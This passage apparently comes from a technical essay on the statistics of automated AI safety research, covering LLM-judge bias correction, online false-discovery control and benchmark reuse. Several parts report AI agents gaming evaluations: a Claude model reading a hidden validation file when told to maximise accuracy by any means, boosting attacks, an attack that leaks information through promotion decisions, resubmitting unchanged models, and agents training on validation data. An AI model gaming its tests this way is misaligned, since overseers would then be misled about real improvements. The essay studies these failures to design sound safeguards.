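To remove a judge's bias, the experimenter needs some answers with trustworthy labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to estimate $q_1$, the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and $q_0$, the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the corrected share is

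$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For the incumbent above, $q_1$ is 0.95, $q_0$ is 0.85 and the judge accepts 79% of answers. The formula gives 0.64/0.80, or 80%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of labels.

Estimating the judge's error rates once and applying them to every candidate can enlarge a false gain. If the experimenter corrects the cautious-sounding candidate with the incumbent's error rates, its failure rate becomes 15% and its false gain grows from 4 points to 5. This happens because the correction divides every difference by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, including differences caused by the judge's errors.

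*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two AI judges scored it 12 to 13 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma 3 look 22 to 33 points worse, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma 3 higher but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. The questions tested knowledge, and judges of safety may behave differently.

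That last method is a form of *prediction-powered inference*. Human graders label a random sample of each model's answers, and the average gap between their labels and the judge's verdicts is used to correct the judge's score on the full set. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to search rankings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when the judge was substantially biased, uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while corrected ones contained it about 90% of the time.

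The number of labels needed depends on how often the judge is wrong. With the error rates in the example above, measuring the judge's bias towards one candidate with a standard error of 2 points takes about 450 labelled answers from each model. That is nearly the whole 500-item benchmark, so people might as well grade all of it. If the judge were wrong on only 2% of answers, 100 labels per model would be enough. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would need 100,000 labels, but the incumbent and the 22 candidates that pass Benjamini–Hochberg would need only 2,300.

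## Testing proposals one after another

Bonferroni and Holm require the number of tests in advance, and Benjamini–Hochberg also requires every p-value before any result can be accepted. Neither is available while an agent keeps proposing changes. A run may stop after 50 candidates or 5,000, and an agent often builds its next candidate on the last accepted one, so the experimenter has to decide on each candidate before testing the next.

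Rerunning Benjamini–Hochberg after every result doesn't solve this. As Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, it can change past decisions. With a 10% FDR limit, a lone candidate with a p-value of 0.04 passes. After two more candidates with high p-values, the cutoff for the smallest p-value drops to 0.033 and the first candidate no longer passes. By then the agents may have trained other models on top of it.

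*Online* procedures give each test its own cutoff, or *level*, before the result arrives. The simplest is *alpha-spending*, which uses a fixed series of levels that add up to the error limit. By the union bound, it controls the FWER under any dependence between the tests. But if the series is endless, the levels must shrink towards zero to keep their sum finite, so late candidates have almost no chance of passing.

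### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, let discoveries pay for further tests. The experimenter starts with a budget called *alpha-wealth* and stakes part of it on each candidate. A stake of $\phi_t$ buys a test at level

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\phi_t}{1+\phi_t}.$$

If the candidate fails, the experimenter loses the stake, which is 0.053 for a test at the 0.05 level. If it passes, the experimenter gets the stake back plus a payout of $\alpha$, the error limit.

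With a starting wealth of $\alpha$, this keeps the *modified FDR*, $E[V]/(E[R]+1)$, at or below $\alpha$. To see why, consider the quantity

$$A = \alpha(R+1) - V - W,$$

where $W$ is the current wealth. $A$ starts at zero. It rises by $\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$ when a candidate fails, stays the same when a real improvement passes, and falls by 1 when a null candidate passes. A null candidate passes with probability at most $\alpha_t$, so testing one changes $A$ on average by at least

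$$(1-\alpha_t)\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t} - \alpha_t = 0.$$

The average of $A$ therefore never drops below zero. Since wealth cannot be negative, $E[V]$ is at most $\alpha(E[R]+1)$.

The modified FDR is the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of discoveries. Controlling it is a weaker guarantee than controlling the ordinary FDR, which is the average of the ratio in each run. Suppose half of all runs produce one discovery, which is false, and the other half produce 99 discoveries, all real. The ordinary FDR is 50%, but the modified FDR is only 1%. Robertson and colleagues report that the two are often, but not always, close in simulations.

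The table shows alpha-investing applied to the ten p-values from the Benjamini–Hochberg example, in the order listed there. The limit is 10%, the starting wealth is 0.10, and the experimenter always stakes half the current wealth.

| Test | Wealth before | Level | p-value | Passes? | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.34 | no | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.046 | no | 0.025 |
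| 3 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.001 | yes | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.059 | 0.62 | no | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.024 | yes | 0.163 |
| 6 | 0.163 | 0.075 | 0.89 | no | 0.081 |
| 7 | 0.081 | 0.039 | 0.0054 | yes | 0.181 |
| 8 | 0.181 | 0.083 | 0.058 | yes | 0.281 |
| 9 | 0.281 | 0.123 | 0.13 | no | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.066 | 0.041 | yes | 0.241 |

Five candidates pass, compared with six under Benjamini–Hochberg. The second candidate fails with a p-value of 0.046 because little wealth is left, while the eighth passes with a higher p-value of 0.058.

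### Order and exhaustion

The order of the tests matters a great deal. Seven of the same ten candidates would pass if they arrived from strongest to weakest, one more than under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none would pass in the reverse order. After nine failures, the level would be about 0.0001, which is below even the strongest candidate's p-value of 0.001.

Before any p-values exist, an experimenter can use earlier research or small pilot runs on other data to decide which ideas are most promising, and test those first. Javanmard and Montanari (2016) observed in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* that procedures of this type benefit from such an ordering. According to Robertson and colleagues, the gain in power can be substantial, but the order matters less when real effects are very common.

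Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, call the exhaustion of wealth "alpha-death". After a long run of null candidates, the procedure may miss all but extremely strong later improvements. They describe the opposite problem as "piggybacking", where early successes build up so much wealth that later null candidates pass easily. In the strongest-first order above, for example, the seventh test has a level of 0.26.

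Automated safety research is prone both to accepting useless changes and to exhausting the error budget. In the Anthropic study's run on a 72-billion-parameter model, none of the last 112 submissions beat the best method so far. An experimenter who tested each submission against the current best could enter such a stretch with a large error budget, accept some useless changes, and then use up the budget.

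Ramdas, Yang and colleagues propose a *decaying-memory FDR* that gives old discoveries less weight. If the weight falls by 1% with each test, a discovery made 100 tests ago counts about a third as much as a new one. This limits piggybacking and allows a procedure that has used up its error budget to stop testing for a while and then restart. However, the guarantee then covers mainly recent discoveries, so it is poorly suited to a model that still contains every change the experimenter has accepted.

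### LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD, which Javanmard and Montanari introduced, replaces the free choice of stakes with a fixed schedule. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues improved it to *LORD++*. The experimenter picks decreasing weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ that add up to one and an initial wealth $W_0$ below $\alpha$. If the discoveries so far came at tests $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$, the level of test $t$ is

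$$\alpha_t = W_0\,\gamma_t + \sum_{j} b_j\,\gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

where $b_j$ is the new budget that discovery $j$ releases. The schedule spreads each budget over later tests. Every discovery releases $\alpha$ except the first, which releases only $\alpha - W_0$, because the false discovery proportion divides by 1 whether there are no discoveries or one. The levels used so far never add up to more than $\alpha$ times the number of discoveries (or $\alpha$ if there are none). Benjamini–Hochberg keeps a similar estimate of the false share below its limit, so LORD++ is roughly its online counterpart. It controls the ordinary FDR when the p-values are independent.

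*SAFFRON* adds an estimate of how many candidates are null. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018) describe it as the online version of running Benjamini–Hochberg with Storey's estimate. Testing a candidate reduces the wealth only if its p-value is above a threshold, usually 0.5, but SAFFRON starts with half the wealth and gains half as much per discovery. These effects roughly cancel when every candidate is null, but when many are real, few p-values exceed 0.5 and the wealth lasts longer.

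*ADDIS* also discards candidates that look harmful. By default, it drops those with p-values above 0.5 without using any of the error budget, and doubles the remaining p-values to correct for the selection. In the worked sweep, it would discard about 98% of any candidates that made the model 4 points worse. This should suit agents whose failed proposals mostly make the model worse, as seems to have been true of the classifier changes that Sun and colleagues studied.

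Robertson and colleagues compared these procedures on simulated streams of 1,000 tests with a 5% limit. Real effects averaged 3 standard errors, and the other candidates were slightly harmful.

- Alpha-spending found fewer than 20% of the real effects, whatever their share of the candidates.
- LORD++ usually found many more, but always substantially fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg.
- SAFFRON beat LORD++ once more than 5% of candidates were real, and Benjamini–Hochberg once more than half were.
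- ADDIS beat Benjamini–Hochberg once more than 20% were real.

ADDIS's advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg comes from discarding harmful candidates and estimating the null share, which an experimenter could also do with a finished batch.

Online testing misses many real effects when they are weaker and rarer. In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them real, LORD found 29% of the real effects, compared with 64% for an uncorrected 0.05 threshold. LORD's FDR was 1.1%, far below the 5% target.

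The worked sweep is harder still for LORD++. With a 10% limit, an initial wealth of 0.05 and the usual schedule, it tests the first candidate at a level of about 0.003. If no candidate passes, the level falls to 0.0002 by the tenth test and 0.00002 by the hundredth. In about 35% of sweeps, LORD++ would accept none of the 1,000 candidates. Bonferroni would accept none in only about 5%, because the number of tests is set in advance and it can divide its budget evenly among them. With 2,000 items per candidate instead of 500, LORD++ would make discoveries often enough to replenish its wealth, and would find roughly 85 of the 100 real improvements.

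### Agents working in parallel

The procedures so far assume that each test finishes before the next one starts, but the five agents in the Anthropic study ran at the same time. *Asynchronous* versions let tests overlap. They set each test's significance level when it starts, using only the results of tests that have already finished. The experimenter deducts each stake when the test starts and adds any payout when the result arrives.

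Suppose five agents test the ten candidates from the table in two groups of five. If each agent stakes half of what the others have left, the first five levels are 0.048, 0.024, 0.012, 0.006 and 0.003. The third candidate passes as before, but its reward comes too late to help the fifth, which now fails. Only two of the ten candidates pass, down from five. Equal stakes would be fairer to the last agent, but every agent would still test without the rewards from discoveries in tests that are still running.

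### A strict limit for a whole run

Alpha-investing tolerates more false discoveries as real ones accumulate. Wu and colleagues' *Statistical Gödel Machines* (October 2025, revised 2026) instead limit the probability of accepting even one null candidate over an entire run. They are named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, but they replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data.

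An agent can propose and screen candidates freely. When it wants to adopt one, the experimenter freezes the candidate and opens a numbered confirmation attempt. With a total error budget of 5%, attempt $k$ has the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

Because $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, the terms cancel in pairs, and the levels never add up to more than 0.05 however long the run lasts. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the probability that attempt $k$ accepts a null candidate is at most $\alpha_k$. By the union bound, the probability of any false acceptance is then at most 5%, even if the attempts are dependent.

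The table shows what this demands from each attempt with the noise and effect size of the worked sweep.

| Attempt | Level | Gain needed on 500 items | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.9 points | 980 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 6.6 points | 2,200 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 8.8 points | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 10.7 points | 4,800 |

The thousandth attempt gets a level of 5×10⁻⁸, the same as a Bonferroni correction for a million candidates, but needs only about five times as many test items as the first. An experimenter who can keep enlarging the test can keep finding improvements, but acceptances eventually stop if the evidence per attempt is capped. Wu and colleagues prove the eventual stop for tests in which the evidence for a candidate cannot exceed a fixed limit, including tests with a fixed number of pass/fail observations.

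In one of their experiments, an agent repeatedly changed the settings of a numerical integration program. When it adopted every change that did better on eight test problems, it made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the 5% run-wide limit, no run adopted a useless or harmful change, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at a constant 0.05 level also produced no errors and reached the same success rate with fewer evaluations. The experiment supports testing changes before adopting them, but gives no reason to prefer a run-wide limit.

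The drawback of the stricter rule was clearer in the simulations with weak effects, where it cut the total improvement by about three quarters, from 0.12 to 0.03 on the simulation's scale. A candidate with a weak real effect had a 29% chance of passing at the 0.05 level, but under 5% at the stricter level applied to the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have passed it only 15% of the time at that attempt, so most of the lost power came from the strict level and the small sample.

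### Betting on one candidate

Online procedures set how strict each test should be. How many items to use on one candidate is a separate question. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each test as a series of bets, so the experimenter can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

PACE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items and ignores those on which they agree. It starts with a wealth $E$ of 1. After each disagreement it updates

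$$E \leftarrow E \times \bigl(1 + \lambda(2w-1)\bigr),$$

where $w$ is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if it loses. With the default $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate once $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 for a 5% error limit, and rejects it if the items run out first. Eight straight wins are enough, as are ten wins and one loss.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, which makes $E$ an e-value. By *Ville's inequality*, $E$ then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The experimenter can therefore check $E$ after every item without raising the error rate above 5%.

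ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts for mathematics problems, using 40 items to decide which changes to accept and 120 others to check them. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. A greedy rule that kept any change that raised the score accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items also accepted only the real improvement, so most of the benefit came from using a test at all.

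In another experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run on average. Each setting had only three to five runs.

ZayxShawn also argues that online FDR control is unnecessary here and too cautious. In one setting, a version with FDR control missed the real improvement. The criticism is partly fair, since LORD++ and similar methods start with very strict significance levels, and a short run may end before any discovery relaxes them.

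But the experiments do not show that a correction is unnecessary. The benchmark had 40 items and PACE required at least eight wins, so it could not accept a change that altered fewer than eight outcomes. Its actual error rate was therefore probably well below 5%, but this advantage disappears on a larger benchmark. According to the paper, the guarantee applies to each decision and not to the whole run, so 1,000 null candidates could produce up to 50 false acceptances.

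In the worked sweep, PACE with its default settings would accept about 36 of the 900 null candidates and roughly 35 of the 100 real ones, so about half of the accepted changes would be false. It finds few real improvements because they win only 60% of the disagreements, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ wealth tends to grow only when a candidate wins more than about 63% of them. With a smaller bet of $\lambda = 0.2$, PACE would accept roughly 41 of the real ones.

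Another weakness of PACE is that resubmitting an unchanged model, as some of Anthropic's agents did, gives it a new chance of up to 5% of being wrongly accepted. Wu and colleagues' rule would count each resubmission as another attempt and test it at a stricter significance level.

An experimenter can combine the two ideas by comparing PACE's wealth with $1/\alpha_t$, where LORD++ or a summable budget sets $\alpha_t$. Wu and colleagues combine betting with their run-wide budget in this way. The constant 5% level is still reasonable for short runs, or when useless changes are harmless and easy to remove.

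### Valid given the past

All these guarantees require each p-value to be valid given the past, meaning that a null candidate has at most an $\alpha_t$ chance of passing at level $\alpha_t$, whatever has happened so far. This is enough to control the modified FDR, but LORD++ and SAFFRON need a further assumption to control the ordinary FDR. The usual proofs assume independence, which *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) relaxes to positive dependence between nearby tests. *e-GAI* (2025) develops versions of both procedures that use e-values and control the FDR as long as each e-value is valid given the past.

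Comparing every candidate with one recorded incumbent score breaks this condition. If that score makes the incumbent look too weak, each false discovery under LORD++ raises the significance level for the next comparison, which uses the same wrong score. Measuring the incumbent again for each test avoids this problem. Choosing candidates based on earlier scores from the same test items also breaks the condition.

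Errors in the assumed noise matter more at the very strict significance levels used in online testing. If the true standard error is 4 points instead of the assumed 2, null candidates pass about four times as often as they should at the 0.05 level, but nearly 200 times as often at the 0.0002 level.

Sargsyan used the Lean proof assistant to establish exactly what an implementation must guarantee. The proof covers the original LORD, which pays the smaller reward $\alpha - W_0$ for every discovery and so is more cautious than LORD++. It has four conditions:

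1. P-values of null candidates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Each level depends only on past information.
3. Each null p-value is independent of past decisions.
4. The levels never exceed the available budget.

Lean checked that LORD's formula stays within the budget and controls the modified FDR. It also checked that the ordinary FDR is controlled when the levels don't depend on earlier discoveries. LORD's levels normally do depend on them, and for that case Sargsyan relies on Javanmard and Montanari's original proof.

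The accompanying software enforces most of these conditions. It updates the budget with every test, and it loads the validation data and runs the statistical test itself instead of leaving this to the agent's code. Sargsyan also built a sandbox that removes the validation file from where the agent's code runs, though the main system does not use it yet. To test the sandbox, Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the file was and asked it to maximise validation accuracy by any available means. Without the sandbox, every working program it wrote read the file, but none could with the sandbox in place.

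The software cannot correct for an invalid test. In an example with five changes to a wine classifier, a common cross-validation test gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass LORD. That test treats overlapping training sets as independent, and in a separate check it passed 37% of null candidates at a nominal 5% level. A valid test on separate data gave p-values of 0.125 or more for all five changes, including one that does help on this dataset.

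Sargsyan's software missed that improvement because it gives every hypothesis its own validation data, which left too few examples for each. On a dataset of 6,000 points, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, it found all three real improvements and rejected both changes that had no effect. The sweep in the worked example would need 500,000 items if each candidate were tested on 500 fresh ones.

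## Reusing one benchmark while the agents learn from it

Creating new test items for every candidate takes a lot of work, so experimenters usually score all the candidates on the same benchmark. The earlier corrections account for this reuse if the agents choose their candidates in advance, but not if later candidates depend on earlier scores.

In an invented example, a benchmark contains 500 borderline requests, and a filter's score is the percentage it correctly refuses or lets through. An agent writes 200 filters that decide by irrelevant details, such as the number of letters in the request, so each is right half the time in the long run. Their scores have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The agent keeps the 100 or so filters that scored above 50% and combines them into one that refuses whatever most of them would refuse. The kept filters average 51.8% on the benchmark, and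 a majority of 100 votes that are each right that often is right about 64% of the time. The combined filter therefore scores about 64% on the benchmark, but it is still right only half the time on new requests.

The agent ran 201 tests, for which a Bonferroni correction requires a score of about 58%. The combined filter beats that score and would pass even a correction for a hundred million tests. Correcting for the number of tests is not enough here because the agent used the scores to pick one of about 10⁶⁰ possible subsets of its 200 filters. A correction for all the subsets would require a score of about 85%.

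Blum and Hardt (2015) call this a boosting attack in *The Ladder*, where they tried it on a simulated machine learning competition. They used 4,000 labels for the leaderboard and held back another 8,000. The combined submission scored well above chance on the leaderboard but at chance on the held-back labels. The false gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions divided by the number of leaderboard labels.

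An agent can make the same mistake without trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst following a common procedure on data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. An agent that checks each ingredient of a training mix on the safety benchmark, then combines the ones that seemed to help, follows much the same procedure.

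Some systems give agents more information from the benchmark than scores. For example, the automated research loop in *MAGNET* (2026) uses the same evaluation set to study the model's errors, select a version and decide when to stop. *MAGNET* warns that this risks adaptive overfitting and recommends a separate test set for the final result.

### Limiting what the benchmark reveals

*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of how to draw valid conclusions when earlier results from the same data influence later questions. One of its main ideas is to count the possible feedback instead of the tests. Suppose the feedback an agent has received so far could have taken $N$ different forms, each leading to a particular next candidate, and the benchmark affects the agent's choice only through this feedback. If each of these $N$ candidates has at most a probability $\beta$ of passing by luck, then by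 the union bound the candidate the agent actually proposes has at most a probability $N\beta$ of passing by luck.

Exact scores make $N$ enormous. A score on 500 items can take 501 values, so ten scores allow about 10²⁷ different histories, compared with 1,024 for ten yes-or-no answers.

Dwork and colleagues used related ideas to design a *reusable holdout* called Thresholdout. The agent works freely on a training set and uses the holdout only to check its training scores. If the two scores are within a threshold of each other, such as 4 points, Thresholdout returns the training score, so the agent learns only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the pure-noise simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

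Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise keeps showing the old best score. With a margin of 5 points, the best score can change only about 20 times, which greatly reduces the number of possible leaderboard histories. A practical version, which sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference, showed only a small bias under the boosting attack. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle machine learning contest, the rankings hardly changed.

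Running several agents can weaken the Ladder's protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. It would therefore need about five times as many items for five agents with separate best scores as for one agent. If the agents share a single best score, the Ladder can treat them as one participant.

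The Ladder and Thresholdout both work better in simulations than their proofs guarantee. For 1,000 submissions and an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the published bounds require about 350,000 items for the Ladder and 7 million for Thresholdout, which is more than any ordinary safety benchmark contains.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues apply the same counting idea to agents that repeatedly modify a system. Their method, REUSE (September 2026), limits the probability of even one false promotion in an entire run, while testing every candidate on the same $n$ items. Each round has four steps:

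1. The agent proposes $K$ candidates. It can use any development data it likes, as well as the record of earlier promotions.
2. REUSE compares each candidate with the incumbent using the paired sign test, which counts the candidate's wins among the items where the two disagree.
3. If any candidates pass at the level for that round, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain.
4. The agent learns which candidate REUSE promoted, if any. It sees no scores, p-values or results on individual items.

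In round $t$, after $p$ earlier promotions, each candidate has the error budget

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^p \times K}.$$

The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ spread the total budget $\alpha$ over any number of rounds and promotions. The term $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ is the number of possible histories. There are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to choose the rounds that had a promotion, and $K$ candidates that REUSE could have promoted in each. The final $K$ accounts for the choice among the current candidates. Half of $\delta_{t,p}$ goes to the sign test and the other half to a confidence bound on the size of the gain.

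For the proof, fix everything about the agent that doesn't depend on the evaluation items, including its random choices and development data. One could then write down, before looking at any items, what the agent would propose after every possible history of decisions. Each candidate on this list is fixed in advance, so its sign test is valid and produces a false promotion with probability at most $\delta_{t,p}$. Adding up the whole list gives

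$$\sum_{t}\sum_{p} \binom{t-1}{p}K^p \times K \times \delta_{t,p}$$
$$= \alpha \sum_{t}\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\sum_{p}\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)} \le \alpha,$$

because neither of the last two sums can exceed 1. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, no comparison on the list produces a false promotion. The real run only ever makes comparisons from the list, so it is free of false promotions too.

Suppose an agent has reached round 50 with 3 earlier promotions, proposes 5 candidates per round, and has a total error budget of 5%. There are 18,424 ways to place the 3 promotions among the first 49 rounds and 125 ways to choose the promoted candidates, or about 2.3 million histories. Multiplying by 2,550 for the round, 20 for the promotions and 5 for the current candidates gives a level of

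$$\delta = \frac{0.05}{2{,}550 \times 20 \times 18{,}424 \times 125 \times 5}$$
$$\approx 0.9 \times 10^{-13}.$$

If the candidate and incumbent disagree on a share $d$ of the items, the smallest gain that REUSE can detect is approximately

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With 20% disagreement, the requirement is 7.8 points on 2,000 items and 3.5 points on 10,000. A candidate with a true gain of 7.8 points would pass about two times in three. The table shows how the requirement changes during a run.

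| Round | Earlier promotions | Level | 500 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0025 | 7.3 points | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 0 | 2×10⁻⁶ | 10.5 points | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 3 | 10⁻¹³ | 15.7 points | 7.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 10⁻³² | none can pass | 12.2 points | 5.5 points |

On the worked sweep's 500 items, REUSE would miss nearly all the real 4-point improvements, starting in the first round. In the last row, a candidate would fail even if it won all 100 disagreements.

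REUSE still needs far less data than testing on fresh items every round. Testing on 2,000 new items per round would remove the need to count histories and could detect a gain as small as 5.1 points in round 50, but it would have used 100,000 items by then. REUSE can detect the same gain after 3 promotions with about 4,700 items in total.

This saving depends on hiding the scores. If the agent had seen exact scores for all 245 earlier candidates, the smallest detectable gain on 2,000 items would be above 60 points by the same counting argument, but a candidate that differs on 20% of items can gain at most 20 points.

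Even promotion decisions leak information, so REUSE requires stronger evidence after each promotion. Sun and colleagues describe an attack on simpler rules that promote the best candidate in a round if its standardised gain exceeds a preset threshold. The agent attaches a random change to each small but real improvement and records which ones are promoted. The promoted random changes tend to be those that happen to suit the evaluation items, and after enough promotions the agent combines them into a candidate with no true gain. They prove that on a large enough benchmark this candidate will almost certainly pass if the thresholds rise too slowly as promotions accumulate. REUSE is not one of these rules, and it guarantees that such an attack succeeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The proof that the attack works uses graded scores, so it doesn't settle whether pass/fail tests must be equally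 strict.

### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in the forest-cover experiment described earlier. The table compares REUSE with three other promotion rules over 30 runs. The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 0.05 level, and the Bonferroni rule divides 0.05 by the 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. "Overstated by" is how much the final gain on the reused items exceeded the gain on 50,000 separate examples.

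| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 items | True final gain, 2,000 items | Overstated by, 2,000 items | False promotions, 10,000 items | True final gain, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each round | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| PACE-style | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

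REUSE matched the final gain of the best-of-round rule with about 3 promotions per run instead of 13. Its confidence bounds were conservative but useful. With 2,000 items, directly comparing the final and starting systems guaranteed an average gain of at least 3.1 points.

REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni probably comes mostly from screening. In the main experiment, REUSE tested only changes that had looked clearly better on a separate development set of 20,000 examples. In a repeat with ten new seeds, this left about four tests per run. If each test involves a single candidate, the fourth test after three promotions has a significance level of about 0.0001, which is looser than the Bonferroni rule's 0.00003. A version of REUSE that used the evaluation set in every round made fewer promotions per run than Bonferroni, with 1.0 compared with 1.3 on 2,000 items and 3.3 compared with 6.5 on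 10,000.

The final test was still useful when the screening was weak. With a development set of 500 examples and a lower screening threshold, REUSE rejected all 9 useless or harmful candidates that reached the final test and made 47 promotions, none of them false. Without the test, the same procedure made 6 false promotions in ten runs.

The results show little sign that adaptive search itself did much harm. The Bonferroni rule's guarantee didn't formally apply, because agents under it saw every score, but none of its 232 promotions across the two benchmark sizes was false. The best-of-round rule overstated its final gain by less than half a point. Repeatedly picking the highest of several noisy scores can mostly explain its many false promotions.

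The agent had little opportunity to overfit, because it could adjust only a few settings of a standard classifier. It was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every item had a known correct label. Sun and colleagues did not test safety metrics, where an agent might write its own training data and an AI judge might grade the answers.

### Why reuse often does little harm

Machine learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, and the results have held up better than worst-case theory would suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, models scored lower on them, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. That year, Roelofs and colleagues found little substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards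 in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. The evidence is less reassuring for tuning training settings. Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that overfitting there was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough to select settings worse than the defaults.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for the good results. Researchers who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best behave as if they were using the Ladder, even when the leaderboard shows every score.

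Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, which is that successful methods are simple. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the final method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimizer and a learning rate. Such a list can hold little information about individual test items.

They tested this idea in June 2026 using Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, covering tabular data, images, text, image generation and reward modelling (predicting which of two answers people prefer). An *explorer* agent trained models and improved them using scores from a validation set, which served as the reused benchmark. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent compressed its method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (roughly, word fragments). A third agent, the *reproducer*, then had to implement the method from only the prompt and the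 training data.

The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The other three were on image tasks where the short prompt left out necessary details. For one language model with about 30 unusual design choices, a 16-token prompt was enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens. On the six datasets tested with an empty prompt, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the reproducers' gains came from the prompts.

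In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the previous best. This one-bit feedback worked as well as full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. It also let Bertran and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by counting the possible feedback histories. With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, the last improvement could have followed any of about 14 million histories, which gives a margin of 4.7 points on 5,000 items. A tighter calculation for pass/fail results gave margins between about 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The actual differences between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

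If this explanation is right, gains from overfitting should disappear when another agent works from a short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise the validation score by any means and gave them the validation examples themselves, in some cases with much smaller validation sets or noisy labels. The agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the validation score at each of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

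This experiment shows that compression can expose blatant overfitting. It provides less evidence about the subtler kind, in which an agent never sees an item but gradually adapts to scores that were high by chance. The 5% tolerance is also relative, so at 94% accuracy it allows a difference of about 4.5 points. A false gain as large as the real improvements in the worked sweep could therefore count as reproduced.

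The formal guarantee for short prompts is weak as well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the bound on 5,000 items is about 19 points. Bertran and colleagues note that useful prompts come from a much smaller set, but nobody has worked out how to measure that set properly.

### Small safety benchmarks

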